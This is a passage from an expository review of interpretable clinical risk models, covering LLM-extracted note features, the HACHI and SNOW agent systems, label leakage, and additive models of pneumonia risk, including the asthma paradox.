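Language models have improved a lot since Flan-T5, and they now extract facts from tidy text about as well as people do. In *Enabling Just-in-Time Clinical Oncology Analysis With Large Language Models* (2025), a model extracted 14 facts from each of 40 synthetic letters with over 99% accuracy, compared with 98% for a human. Accuracy is lower on real notes. *Development of a large language model clinical variable extraction pipeline* (2026) reports over 90% on the records of more than 6,000 patients with lymphedema, a chronic swelling, and the radiation oncology study that found the faulty reference values reports 84%.

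A feature can be unreliable even when its overall accuracy is high, especially if the feature is rare. Narain and colleagues compared Llama's answers for three features with experts' labels. For pancreatitis, accuracy was 92%, recall 0.96 and precision 0.24. At those rates, about 27 of every 1,000 patients have pancreatitis, and Llama would identify 26 of them but also wrongly label about 82 others as having it. Answering "no" for every patient would be more accurate, at 97%. Pneumonia showed the same pattern, with a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.56. Like CHiLL, Narain and colleagues' system split long notes into chunks and counted a "yes" in any chunk as a "yes" for the patient, which probably explains many of the false positives.

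Chaiken, Khowal and colleagues (2026) apply this approach carefully in *Enhancing Extubation Failure Prediction with LLM-Derived Features from Respiratory Therapy Clinical Notes*. They predicted which patients at three Seattle hospitals would die or need a ventilator again within seven days of coming off one. With lung specialists, they defined 15 features, such as weak cough and thick sputum, and let Llama 3 answer that a note didn't mention a feature. They then labelled 200 notes by hand to test the model's answers. The F1 score ranged from about 0.52 for spontaneous cough to 0.99 for thick sputum, and they dropped features that scored poorly or duplicated others.

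Adding the remaining note features to measurements and drug doses raised the AUROC from 0.733 to 0.752. The confidence intervals overlap widely, but the gain disappeared when the researchers shuffled the note features, which is consistent with the features carrying real information. At the target sensitivity, the gain would mean about five fewer false alarms per 100 patients. Gradient boosting, a black-box alternative, reached an AUROC of 0.671 on the same inputs.

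### Questions that restate the outcome

McInerney and colleagues raise the problem that, in a model that predicts death, the question "Is the patient at risk of death?" would be a strong feature but would not tell a clinician why the risk is high. Greater accuracy would not solve this. When they asked Flan-T5 for the outcome directly, its answers predicted death slightly better than the whole CHiLL model did (0.816 against 0.806). A model built on such a feature would still count as inherently interpretable, because the clinician could see exactly how much the answer added to the risk score, but not how the language model reached that answer.

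Questions that nearly restate the outcome are easy to include by mistake. McInerney and colleagues removed two X-ray labels, consolidation and pleural effusion, because each had a question that matched it exactly. But they kept "Is this patient normal?" for predicting the label "no finding", and "Is the condition life-threatening?" for predicting death. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (2026), a team revises a model's questions over several rounds, and an early model for brain injury included "Does the note mention a brain bleed?"

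Narain and colleagues asked Llama for its overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS. A clinician had created the reference labels by reading the same kinds of notes, so Llama was repeating the labelling task. In one patient, Llama's impression caused a false alarm. The researchers corrected it by changing the answer to "no", but a clinician could make that edit only after deciding that the patient did not have ARDS.

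Removing the language model's interpretation of a patient's record may reduce predictive performance only slightly. In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini summarise patients' records for 15 prediction tasks and trained a classifier on embeddings of the summaries. They compared summaries that included the model's interpretation, the same summaries with the interpretation removed, and summaries that listed only facts from the start.

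| AUROC, average of 15 tasks | 10 patients per class | All training data |
|---|---|---|
| With interpretation | 0.701 | 0.772 |
| Interpretation stripped out | 0.687 | 0.770 |
| Facts only | 0.662 | 0.737 |

With plenty of training data, removing the verdicts from the summaries made almost no difference. The fact lists did worse, but they left out useful details, such as which tests were missing. The stripped summaries may still benefit indirectly from the verdict, since the model chose which facts to include while assessing the risk. The records were structured data converted to text, so the result may not hold for notes.

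### Checks before and during use

The first check is to audit the answers to each question separately. A clinician should answer from the note before seeing the language model's answer, because it is easy to agree with an answer already given. A random sample works badly for rare findings, because 100 notes would include about three patients with pancreatitis. Checking 50 "yes" answers and 50 "no" answers for each question is more useful. The auditor should also compare patients who had the outcome with those who didn't. If wrong "yes" answers are much more common among patients who had the outcome, the feature carries information beyond the finding it is meant to record.

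Human answers also need checking. In *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* (2026), people matched the reference for 68% of entries when they extracted facts by hand and for 89% when a language model helped them.

The team can also use the audited answers for a test adapted from *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, replacing the language model's answers in the regression with the correct ones. If the features represent the answers to their questions, the predictions should improve or stay the same. If the predictions get worse, the regression was relying on other information in the language model's numbers.

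The second check is to read the signs of the coefficients. Clinicians should write down the sign they expect for each question before they see the results, since people can usually think of a reason for either sign afterwards. A surprising sign may come from wrong answers, an overlapping question, or how staff record information. Chaiken and colleagues found that a diagnosis of acute respiratory failure was associated with fewer failures after patients came off the ventilator. They suspect that doctors often leave out the diagnosis when a head injury or stroke is the main problem. McInerney and colleagues left open whether deleting features with the wrong sign makes predictions better elsewhere.

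The third check is to ban questions that restate the outcome. McInerney and colleagues suggest asking only about things a person can verify in the record. This allows "Does the patient have an enlarged heart?" but rules out "Is the patient at risk of death?", which asks for a prediction. To find less obvious cases, the team can fit the regression with one question at a time and look closely at any that does nearly as well alone as the full model. A strong feature isn't necessarily a bad one. In Chaiken and colleagues' study, time on the ventilator had an AUROC of 0.658 by itself, and anyone can look it up.

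## Clinicians revising a model round by round: HACHI

CHiLL's regression can use only the questions its radiologist thought of, and notes contain far more facts than anyone can list in advance. HACHI, a system from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), leaves the search for questions to an AI agent, a language model that can run statistical software. A clinical team reviews the model the agent builds, changes the agent's instructions and has it search again. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* describes two case studies, on head injuries in children and kidney injury after surgery.

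### How the agent finds its questions

The agent starts by reducing each note to short phrases, such as "neck pain". A regression on these phrases shows which are associated with the outcome, and the language model turns those with the strongest associations into a first set of yes-or-no questions. The language model then answers every question for every patient, much as in CHiLL, and the agent fits a logistic regression to the answers.

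The regression has a lasso penalty. It chooses the coefficients that maximise the average log score minus

λ × (|b₁| + |b₂| + …)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This pulls all the coefficients towards zero and sets the least useful ones to exactly zero, which helps to prevent overfitting when there are only a few hundred patients.

Next, the agent tries to replace one question at a time. In a five-question model, it fits the other four questions and looks for phrases that explain what those four fail to predict. The language model writes several candidate questions from these phrases and answers them from the notes. The agent fits a new five-question model with each candidate and compares the AUROCs on patients it did not use for fitting. The best candidate replaces the old question if it performs better. Ten of these steps cover each question in a five-question model twice.

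The prompts forbid questions that join two ideas with "or", questions that nearly everyone would answer the same way, and questions that nearly duplicate one already in the model. The published paper describes the answers as plain yes or no, which should limit concept leakage. But in the preprint of *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, the first-round prompt specifies a probability from 0 to 1, and its sample answer includes a 0.5.

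After each search, the team reviews a web page showing the questions, their coefficients, the language model's answers for each patient and the patients the model got wrong. Clinicians and data scientists discuss the problems, and the data scientists change the prompts, the data or the code. Each review took one to two hours, and the teams stopped after three or four rounds. UCSF's *How new AI framework can help doctors build better tools* (2026) puts the total at less than eight hours, for a process that often takes months. That total includes review and feedback but excludes assembling the data.

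### Four rounds on children's head injuries

A child with a head injury may need a CT scan to rule out a brain injury, but the radiation can cause cancer. The team of one paediatric emergency doctor, one data analyst and three data scientists wanted five questions that would predict which children had a traumatic brain injury. They took the records of 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without from two emergency departments, at the Oakland and Mission Bay campuses of the same children's hospital. To guard against leakage, they used only the history and examination from the doctors' notes, and only triage and nursing notes timestamped before the scan.

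| Round | Questions and coefficients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of consciousness +2.70; brain bleed +1.74; neurological event +1.58; note mentions a coma score +1.23; seizure-free +1.10 | 0.92 |
| 2 | Loss of consciousness +3.46; normal coma score and at least 2 years old +1.50; convulsions +1.04; altered mental state +0.82; cranial nerves intact −0.65 | 0.90 |
| 3 | Loss of consciousness +4.34; history of mild brain injury +1.41; bruise at the back of the head +1.21; vision changes +1.07; memory intact −0.53 | 0.90 |
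| 4 | Loss of consciousness +1.58; altered mental state +0.73; headaches +0.25; head trauma +0.08; normal gait −0.22 | 0.91 |

The round 1 AUROC of 0.92 surprised the team, and two of the questions made them suspicious of it. A "yes" to "brain bleed" multiplied the odds of a brain injury by 5.7, but doctors usually learn of a bleed from the CT scan, and the model should help them decide whether to order that scan. The team found that half of the patients concerned had come from another emergency department with a diagnosis or scan results already in hand. For others, the notes mentioned scan results but were timestamped before the scan was ordered. Removing all these patients left 304 of the 400 children with a brain injury. On the cleaned data, the round 1 model's AUROC was 0.88, so the later models improved on it despite scoring below 0.92.

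The other suspicious question was whether the note mentioned a Glasgow Coma Scale score, a standard rating of how conscious a patient is. The answer showed only whether somebody had written down a score, so the model was using a note-taking habit to predict brain injury. For round 2, the team required every question to begin "Does the note mention the patient having…".

After this change, a normal coma score oddly raised the predicted risk. The most likely cause is the same writing habit. A "yes" still required a recorded score, so a child whose note had none counted as a "no", the same as a child with a bad score. The question also included the child's age, which could have affected the coefficient's sign too. The team kept the question's wording but changed the search to accept a new question only if its coefficient had the sign the language model predicted on clinical grounds.

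The round 3 model had sensible questions and signs, and its AUROC was still 0.90. The team then calculated the AUROC for each campus and got 0.93 at Oakland and 0.71 at Mission Bay. Oakland, a trauma referral centre that sees more serious injuries, had supplied three quarters of the patients. Loss of consciousness separated children with and without brain injuries well at Oakland but not at Mission Bay.

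For round 4, the team gave the two campuses equal weight, so each Mission Bay child counted about three times as much as an Oakland child. In the new model, loss of consciousness multiplied the odds by 5 instead of 77. The AUROC stayed at 0.93 at Oakland and rose to 0.86 at Mission Bay. In the preprint, the Mission Bay AUROC was 0.80 with the same questions and coefficients, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Mission Bay contributed at most about 200 children, and only some of them were in the test set.

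The answer to the final model's question about head trauma was "yes" for 95% of the children, since all of them were there for a suspected head injury. The team found that the exceptions included children whose injury nobody had witnessed, such as an abandoned child. With a coefficient of 0.08, the question hardly affects the predicted risk. The first-round prompt included head trauma and loss of consciousness as sample questions, so the agent may not have found them by itself. But when the researchers ran a search without telling the language model what outcome it was predicting, it still found several established risk factors.

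### What reading the questions could and could not reveal

A doctor could spot "brain bleed", the coma-score habit and the odd sign by reading five lines. If the team had fine-tuned a black-box model on the same notes, they would have seen an AUROC of 0.92 and had little reason to doubt it. Testing it on randomly chosen patients would not have helped, because both the training and test data would have included transferred children.

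The team found the gap between the campuses only through an ordinary validation check, which would work equally well on a black box. Nothing about round 3's questions looked wrong when read. The readable model helped explain the gap, though, because the team could check how well loss of consciousness worked as a predictor at each campus.

Reviewers can also miss visible faults. The round 1 model had a positive coefficient for being seizure-free, and the team did not list this as a problem. "History of mild brain injury" in round 3 is also worrying, because a note could use those words about the current injury.

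An agent working alone would have had no reason to drop "brain bleed", since the question improved the score it was optimising. *LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in this situation. The agents chose inputs for a model that predicts death in hospital, and some of the available inputs, such as length of stay, become known only after the prediction is due. When no rule excluded such inputs, DeepSeek Flash and GPT-6 Astra each chose at least one in all ten runs. When the instructions said to predict at admission, neither chose any in ten runs. Two older models given the same instruction still chose such inputs in nine and four of their ten runs.

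A simple selection algorithm with no language model also chose the leaking inputs, which suggests that the problem comes from rewarding accuracy alone. AUROC is a poor warning sign of leakage. In an artificial dataset that Bao and colleagues built, leakage raised one model's AUC-PR from 0.27 to 0.45, while its effect on AUROC was consistently smaller.

Clear instructions therefore help a great deal when every input has a known time. HACHI's team had already applied such a rule to the timestamps, but it failed because notes written before the scan contained results from another hospital. The team discovered this only because someone read the question, doubted it and checked the records.

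### Should the signs have to match expectations?

The sign rule made the model more plausible without making it less faithful. But it removed one of the best checks on a model of this kind. Once every coefficient must have the expected sign, the signs are no longer evidence that the data and the answers are sound.

The sign rule can also remove a finding that is surprising but true. Suppose that most leg swelling at the invented patient's hospital is a side effect of amlodipine, and that patients with swollen legs are less likely than the others to have pulmonary edema. A negative coefficient for leg swelling would be correct, and seeing it would prompt somebody to ask about the drug. But the search would reject the question, so nobody would see the coefficient. The rule would also have hidden the finding that asthma seemed to lower the risk of death from pneumonia, which the next section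 describes.

HACHI's search is a faster, simplified version of BC-LLM, a method in which the data can override the language model's expectations. In *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024) had the language model propose a question after seeing part of the data, and used the remaining patients to decide whether to keep it. If those patients' outcomes are at least as probable with the new question as with the old one, the method accepts the new question. If they are only 40% as probable, it accepts the new question with a probability of 40%. Feng and colleagues expect the language model to make mistakes, and they proved that with enough data the method settles on the most predictive questions even when the language model's expectations are poor. HACHI's sign rule instead lets the language model's expectations override the data.

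The rule is still defensible for a small dataset, where a wrong sign is often noise, and it did not lower the AUROC here. Doctors may also refuse to use a score in which a normal test result raises the patient's predicted risk. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the rule but show the team each rejected question, with its sign and the accuracy it would have added. In round 3, such a list might have prompted the team to examine how doctors record coma scores.

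### How much better than the existing rule?

Emergency doctors already use a rule called PECARN to decide which children need a scan. When a language model extracted the rule's items from the same notes, the rule had an AUROC of 0.75. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that searches the medical literature, listed risk factors in a single round of brainstorming, and a regression using them reached 0.85. The agent's first attempt, before any feedback, reached 0.88 on the cleaned data, and the clinicians' reviews added 0.03.

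The AUROC may understate how much the reviews mattered. The researchers set each model's threshold to catch about 90% of the brain injuries, then counted how many of the children without brain injuries it correctly cleared.

| Model | Brain injuries caught | Other children cleared |
|---|---|---|
| PECARN, from notes | 94% | 56% |
| One-time brainstorming | 91% | 64% |
| HACHI, round 1 | 91% | 48% |
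| HACHI, round 2 | 91% | 62% |
| HACHI, round 3 | 91% | 75% |
| HACHI, round 4 | 91% | 81% |

On these figures, using the final model would send 19 of every 100 uninjured children for an unnecessary scan, compared with 44 using PECARN. But the confidence intervals are wide, running from 55% to 88% for the final model's 81% and from 15% to 91% for round 1's 48%.

The comparison also puts PECARN at a disadvantage. PECARN's designers wanted to identify children at very low risk of a clinically important brain injury, while HACHI's team predicted any recorded diagnosis from a list of codes. PECARN is meant to miss almost no children with such injuries, so a model that misses 9 of every 100 brain injuries could not replace it. Its AUROC of 0.75 here also depends on what doctors wrote down and how the language model interpreted it, so it doesn't show how well PECARN works when a doctor examines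 the child.

The researchers suggest that doctors could answer HACHI's five questions instead of a language model. This would remove the risk of a misread note, but it would change what the answers mean. In training, a child who walked normally counted as a "no" for normal gait if the note didn't mention it, whereas a doctor at the bedside would answer "yes". The coefficients might no longer fit, so the hospital would have to test the model again with doctors' answers.

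The team also looked at results on the held-out patients after each round and changed the model in response, so by round 4 those patients were no longer a fully independent test. Bao and colleagues avoid this by using one group of patients for reviews and a separate final test set only once.

### Three rounds on kidney injury

The second team, led clinically by an anaesthetist, predicted which adults would develop acute kidney injury within seven days of general surgery. They used anaesthetists' preoperative notes for 800 patients who developed the injury and 800 who did not, and limited the model to ten questions.

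Round 1 reached an AUROC of only 0.60. The default prompts had told the agent to look for patient characteristics, so its questions left out the type of operation, which often matters more. The team added surgical factors and some examples from the anaesthetist to the prompts, and the AUROC rose to 0.70. To find this problem, the anaesthetist had to notice what was missing from the list of questions, which takes more expertise than objecting to a strange question on it.

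In round 3, the team asked for tighter definitions, because two doctors could easily disagree about whether surgery was "high-risk". The new version added "e.g., major abdominal surgery or anticipated blood loss > 500 mL". The team also told the agent to consider medicines, but in the final model medicines appear only as examples in the questions about high blood pressure and infection. The AUROC rose to 0.73.

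| AUROC | Original period | Later patients |
|---|---|---|
| HACHI, round 1 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| HACHI, round 2 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HACHI, round 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Kheterpal score | 0.64–0.66 | 0.67 |
| One-time brainstorming, 30 questions | 0.70 | 0.67 |

The later patients had surgery between April and December 2024, after the period covered by the training data. Results in this group confirm the large gain from adding surgical factors and HACHI's lead over the Kheterpal score, an older set of risk factors for the same complication. They do not confirm that tighter definitions improved accuracy, since the AUROC fell slightly from 0.77 to 0.76. Tighter definitions may still be useful if they make doctors' answers to the model's questions more consistent.

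Even the final model is not very useful for ruling out kidney injury. At a threshold that caught 92% of cases in the original period, it ruled out kidney injury in only 31% of the patients who did not develop it.

### From a balanced sample to a real risk

Both teams began with equal numbers of patients with and without the outcome, which is an efficient way to study an uncommon event. But a model trained on such a sample predicts risk as if half of all patients had the outcome, so its predicted risks are far too high for ordinary use, an error the AUROC doesn't measure.

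If the hospital knows the true rate, it can correct the log odds:

corrected log odds = model's log odds + ln(π/(1−π)) − ln(s/(1−s))

Here π is the true share of patients with the outcome and s is their share in the training sample. When s is one half, the last term is zero. Kidney injury follows between 2% and 25% of operations, depending on the patients and the surgery. An output of 80% corresponds to a real risk of about 8% where the true rate is 2% and about 57% where it is 25%.

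The same problem affects the share of warnings that are correct. In a balanced sample, 83% of the children flagged by the final head-injury model would have a brain injury. If the true rate of brain injury were 5%, only 20% of the flagged children would have one.

The formula assumes that the sampled patients are typical of those with and without the outcome. This assumption is reasonable for the kidney study, which sampled at random from all general surgery patients. In the head-injury study, the team removed some patients and reweighted the campuses, so each campus would need to check the calibration on its own recent patients.

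All the results are also retrospective and come from one institution, whose staff built and reviewed the models. Another team might have raised different objections and ended up with different questions. UCSF plans to test the models in clinical practice.

### SNOW: generating features without clinicians

SNOW, the agent system that Wang and colleagues tested on prostate cancer, searches for features without clinicians. One agent reads the notes and proposes features, and another extracts their values. A third compares a sample of the values with the notes, then keeps the feature, drops it, cleans it up or has it extracted again with better instructions. This cycle repeats until the third agent accepts or rejects the feature. Another agent writes code to compute summaries, such as the highest tumour grade in any part of the prostate.

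SNOW's features gave an AUROC of 0.761, close to the 0.771 from the clinicians' own features and above the 0.691 from structured data alone. Wang and colleagues conclude that such a system can replace the manual work, but their study had 11 recurrences, too few to establish that.

The task also suited automation. SNOW's features came mostly from biopsy reports, which list the tumour's grade and extent in each region, and pathologists already know that both matter. Leakage was unlikely because a biopsy done before treatment can't show whether the cancer came back years later. The emergency notes in the head-injury study were much messier, and the kidney study depended on a category of risk factor that the agent's instructions had left out.

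SNOW's checking agent would probably have approved "brain bleed", because it checks whether the extracted values are accurate, complete and consistent, and the notes did mention the bleeds. None of SNOW's agents is assigned to check whether a doctor would have known about the bleed before ordering the scan. But SNOW's features have readable names and definitions, so a clinician could still review the list before anyone used the model.

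## An additive model on structured data: pneumonia risk and asthma

The best-known argument for readable risk models comes from a pneumonia project in the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. Researchers from several institutions wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. They used structured data, such as age, blood tests and X-ray findings.

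The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which had an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate model, made up of if-then rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. Without hospital treatment, their risk would have been much higher. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit could therefore send patients with asthma home without the care they needed.

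The researchers assumed that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They could have fixed this, for example by removing asthma from the inputs, but they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received more intensive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern for asthma, but people inspecting the model could see the negative coefficient and change it.

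### One curve per variable

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a generalised additive model, or GAM. It calculates

log odds = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

where b₀ is a base value and each f with one variable is a curve that converts that variable into an amount of log odds. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A GAM's curve can stay flat until age 50 and then climb.

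The researchers built the curves from many small decision trees, each using a single variable. They then searched for pairs of variables whose joint effect the curves had missed, and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. One pair was age and cancer, because risk rose with age in patients without cancer but was highest in the youngest patients with cancer. A heat map can show the joint effect of a pair, as a graph shows the effect of a single variable.

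Suppose a small invented model for pneumonia has a base value of −2.2, which is a risk of 10%, and this age curve:

| Age | 40 | 60 | 75 | 85 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds added | −0.4 | −0.1 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +0.3 |

If a patient's other curves add up to zero, the risk is 12% at age 75 and 17% at 85. For a much sicker patient whose other curves add up to 2.0, it is 50% at 75 and 60% at 85. In both cases, the odds at 85 are about 1.5 times the odds at 75. A clinician reading the age curve would ask why the risk falls between 85 and 95. Perhaps the data include very few 95-year-olds, or only the healthiest people live that long.

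### What the pneumonia model revealed

The pneumonia dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died. It came from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, according to Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), who reanalysed it in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. Caruana and colleagues trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also predicted 30-day readmission at a large hospital, training on about 196,000 patients and testing on about 101,000.

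| AUROC | Death from pneumonia | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The original neural network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the pneumonia data, so the additive model roughly matched it.

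The additive model also predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and this time the pattern was visible in a graph. Lengerich and colleagues put the reduction in the odds of death at 20%. The graphs also showed reductions of 18% for chronic lung disease and more than 30% for a history of chest pain. The researchers in the 1990s project had not noticed either of these, so their worry about undiscovered problems was justified.

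Other graphs revealed problems in the data. The heart-rate curve had a strange shape because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of 0, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found a similar problem in intensive-care data. Predicted risk dropped sharply where a lung-function measure was exactly 332. Staff often skipped the measurement in healthier patients, and someone had filled the gaps with the average, 332.

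Reading every graph is practical with the pneumonia model's 56 terms but not with the readmission model's 4,456. For that model, Caruana and colleagues instead listed the terms that added most to each patient's risk.

### Editing the model

Because the model adds its terms together, someone can change one curve and leave the rest alone. In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) introduced GAM Changer, a tool that lets doctors redraw curves on a screen, and used it on the pneumonia model. With a physician, they set the asthma term to zero, so that asthma no longer affected the prediction. They also removed a drop in risk after age 100, which changed the classification of two of the 5,000 patients used to check the edits. Both patients had survived, but the edited model classified them as deaths.

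A small loss of accuracy doesn't show whether an edit was right. The test patients with asthma received the same intensive treatment as the training patients, so a model that gives them a low risk will look accurate and well calibrated. Suppose the edited model gives a group of them a 10% risk. If asthma cuts the odds of death by 20% under existing care, only about 8% will die, and the model will seem to overestimate their risk. This error is deliberate, because the hospital wants to know the risk before deciding on treatment. Setting asthma's effect to zero is also a compromise, because untreated asthma probably raises the risk, but these data can't show by how much, since every patient was in hospital.

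People can also disagree about what to edit. GAM Changer's designers asked seven data scientists to try it on a model that predicts whether borrowers repay loans. Five thought it made sense that applicants with very little debt scored lower, since they might have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, and one left them alone. One of the two who raised them warned that anyone could add "whatever relationship they want". The tool therefore records every edit with a reason and lets users undo it.

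### Correlated variables

As with overlapping questions in CHiLL, an additive model can split the credit between correlated variables in many ways. Blood urea and creatinine, for example, both tend to rise when the kidneys fail. Suppose every patient in the training data has either both values high or neither, and that having both high adds 1.0 to the log odds. One model might give high urea +1.0 and high creatinine 0, another +0.5 each, and a third +1.5 and −0.5. All three make the same predictions for these patients.

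The models give different predictions for a new patient with high urea but normal creatinine, a pattern that bleeding in the gut can cause. If the patient's risk would otherwise be 10%, the models predict 23%, 15% and 33%.

Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, show that whole curves can trade credit in the same way:

f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) ≈ [f₁(x₁) + h₁(x₁)] + [f₂(x₂) − h₂(x₂)]

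This holds whenever h₁(x₁) is close to h₂(x₂) for the patients in the data. A test of the problem used artificial data in which one variable affected the outcome directly and another only helped to determine the first. Models that used one or the other had nearly the same typical error, 0.528 and 0.539, but differed in which variable they showed as important.

*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposed a training penalty that discourages correlated curves. Zhang and colleagues found that curves trained with this penalty could still be related in non-linear ways. They recommend showing experts several equally accurate models instead of one.

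The training method also affects the curves an additive model learns. Chang and colleagues compared two additive models of similar accuracy on the COMPAS data about defendants. The one trained by updating each variable's curve in turn showed a clear effect of race. The other, trained by always updating the curve of the most useful variable first, showed almost none, probably because correlated variables had absorbed the effect. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that a variable is irrelevant.

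Overlapping variables also make it harder to explain one patient's risk. In the readmission study, the four leading terms for a patient with a 93% risk all counted earlier hospital stays, either in total or in the last 12, 6 and 3 months. Together they added 1.11 to the log odds, which triples the odds. This total is more informative than the four separate scores, because another model could easily have split it differently among such overlapping counts.

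Credit sharing also affects how to remove a variable. Setting the asthma curve to zero leaves the other curves unchanged. If the team instead deletes asthma from the data and retrains the model, the model could attribute some of asthma's apparent benefit to chronic lung disease and wheezing, and patients with asthma would still get a lower predicted risk. To repair the model, it is better to keep the variable during training and set its curve to zero afterwards.

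Even that may not remove the whole effect. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) built models to identify people who had ever had a heart attack. At one threshold, their additive model found 89% of the affected men but only 75% of the affected women. Setting every term that involved sex to zero reduced the average gap from 12.8 percentage points to 4.3. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to variables that partly stand in for sex. Adjusting the base value separately for men and women reduced the gap to about 1 point.

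### Association and treatment

A curve shows how risk varies among patients who received the usual care, so it doesn't show what would happen if a doctor changed the variable or withheld treatment. In the pneumonia data, patients with creatinine above 5 mg/dL, a sign of advanced kidney failure, had a lower predicted risk of death than patients with somewhat lower values. Lengerich and colleagues warn that a system using such a model to choose treatments might recommend ones that keep creatinine high.

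They looked for the cause of similar patterns in MIMIC-IV, which records treatments. The risk of death was highest at creatinine levels of 3 to 5 mg/dL and fell sharply above that range. Continuous dialysis use jumped at 3 mg/dL and again at 6. Patients with sodium above 155 mEq/L also had a lower risk than those at 145, the top of the healthy range, and doctors gave much more fluid and electrolyte replacement once sodium reached about 150. These patterns support treatment as the explanation but don't prove it.

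The evidence about asthma is less direct. Caruana and colleagues present intensive treatment as the reason for the low death rate, while the GAM Changer paper, which Caruana co-wrote, says only that researchers suspect it. The case against using the pattern for admission decisions holds either way, because a model trained only on hospital patients can't show how patients with asthma would do at home.

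### How much accuracy additive models lose

In the most direct recent comparison, Bin Tareaf and colleagues trained ten models on survey answers from 442,067 Americans. The additive model's AUROC was 0.8430, against 0.8440 for the best black box, a large model pretrained on other tables. That loss is close to zero, although *Using tree-based ensemble methods to produce a population-based mortality risk score* describes additive boosting models as methods that "sacrifice accuracy for explainability". The additive model also scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the black box took 19 minutes.

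The choice of inputs mattered far more. A previous angina diagnosis and a chest scan had raised every model's AUROC by about 0.05 through leakage, because both often follow a heart diagnosis.

But the survey was an easy test for an additive model. Plain logistic regression reached 0.8405, so the data had little complexity left for a black box to capture. Intensive-care data can be harder. In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026), gradient boosting predicted deaths at outside hospitals with an AUROC about 0.09 higher than logistic regression. That comparison didn't include an additive model with curves, which might have closed much of the gap. In Caruana and colleagues' readmission study, curves alone recovered 87% of the difference between logistic regression and boosted trees, and adding the pairs recovered nearly all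 the rest.

Some readable models are less accurate than complex ones. *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.91 for a transparent scoring system and 0.94 for XGBoost, a boosted-tree method. *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* found no significant difference between XGBoost and logistic regression in emergency patients, but the confidence interval included an advantage of up to 0.04 for XGBoost.

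The largest recent benchmark, *TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle the question. It compared 23 models on 94 biomedical datasets, many from genetics or drug research. Pretrained models did best as a group, but the top ten models did not differ significantly. Penalised linear models were only moderately competitive, and the benchmark included no boosted additive model. A hospital should therefore expect a small loss of accuracy from using an additive model, and sometimes none, and should measure the loss on its own data by comparing the model with a boosted-tree model trained on the same inputs.

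### Checks on the curves

Clinicians can start by looking for curves that contradict physiology. A dip in risk in the middle of a curve is often normal, because for measures such as sodium, both low and high values are dangerous. A peak in the middle is more suspicious, since it means the sickest patients appear safer than moderately sick ones. Sudden jumps at round numbers are also suspicious, because doctors often start treatment at such thresholds. Lengerich and colleagues wrote statistical tests that search for both patterns automatically.

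For each suspicious curve, the team should check whether treatment explains its shape. If the records include treatments, the team can plot how often patients received them at each value of the variable, as Lengerich and colleagues did with dialysis. For asthma, the team would compare how quickly patients with and without the condition reached intensive care. The team should also check how staff recorded missing values.

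Next, the team can refit the model without the asthma variable and compare the remaining curves with the originals. If chronic lung disease now looks more protective, the original model was splitting a shared effect between the two variables. If the AUROC barely changes, other variables may carry most of the same information, or asthma may matter for too few patients to change the AUROC much. The refit is only a test, and the team should make any repair in the original model.

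Finally, the team can refit the model on different random samples of patients, and on another year or hospital, and compare the curves. Bumps and dips that appear in only some of the curves are probably noise. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that curves fitted to 2023 data matched those from 2022 within their margins of uncertainty. But a stable curve can mislead if doctors keep treating patients the same way. For example, the drop in risk at very high sodium appeared in all three versions of MIMIC that Lengerich and colleagues studied, which together span decades of care at one hospital.

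## Adding up risk from retrieved text evidence: a 2024 diagnosis system

An additive model can fit a curve to age or blood urea, but not to a phrase such as "new leg swelling", which has no numeric scale. McInerney and colleagues' 2024 system handles such phrases with two language models. One writes short snippets of evidence from the notes, and a smaller one converts each snippet into an amount of log odds. They aimed to prevent missed and late diagnoses, many of which happen because doctors don't find information that is already in the record.

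The system covers pneumonia, pulmonary edema and cancer in intensive-care patients from MIMIC-III. The researchers chose these conditions because infections, vascular problems and cancer account for about three quarters of the harm from misdiagnosis. They treated pulmonary edema and heart failure as one condition.

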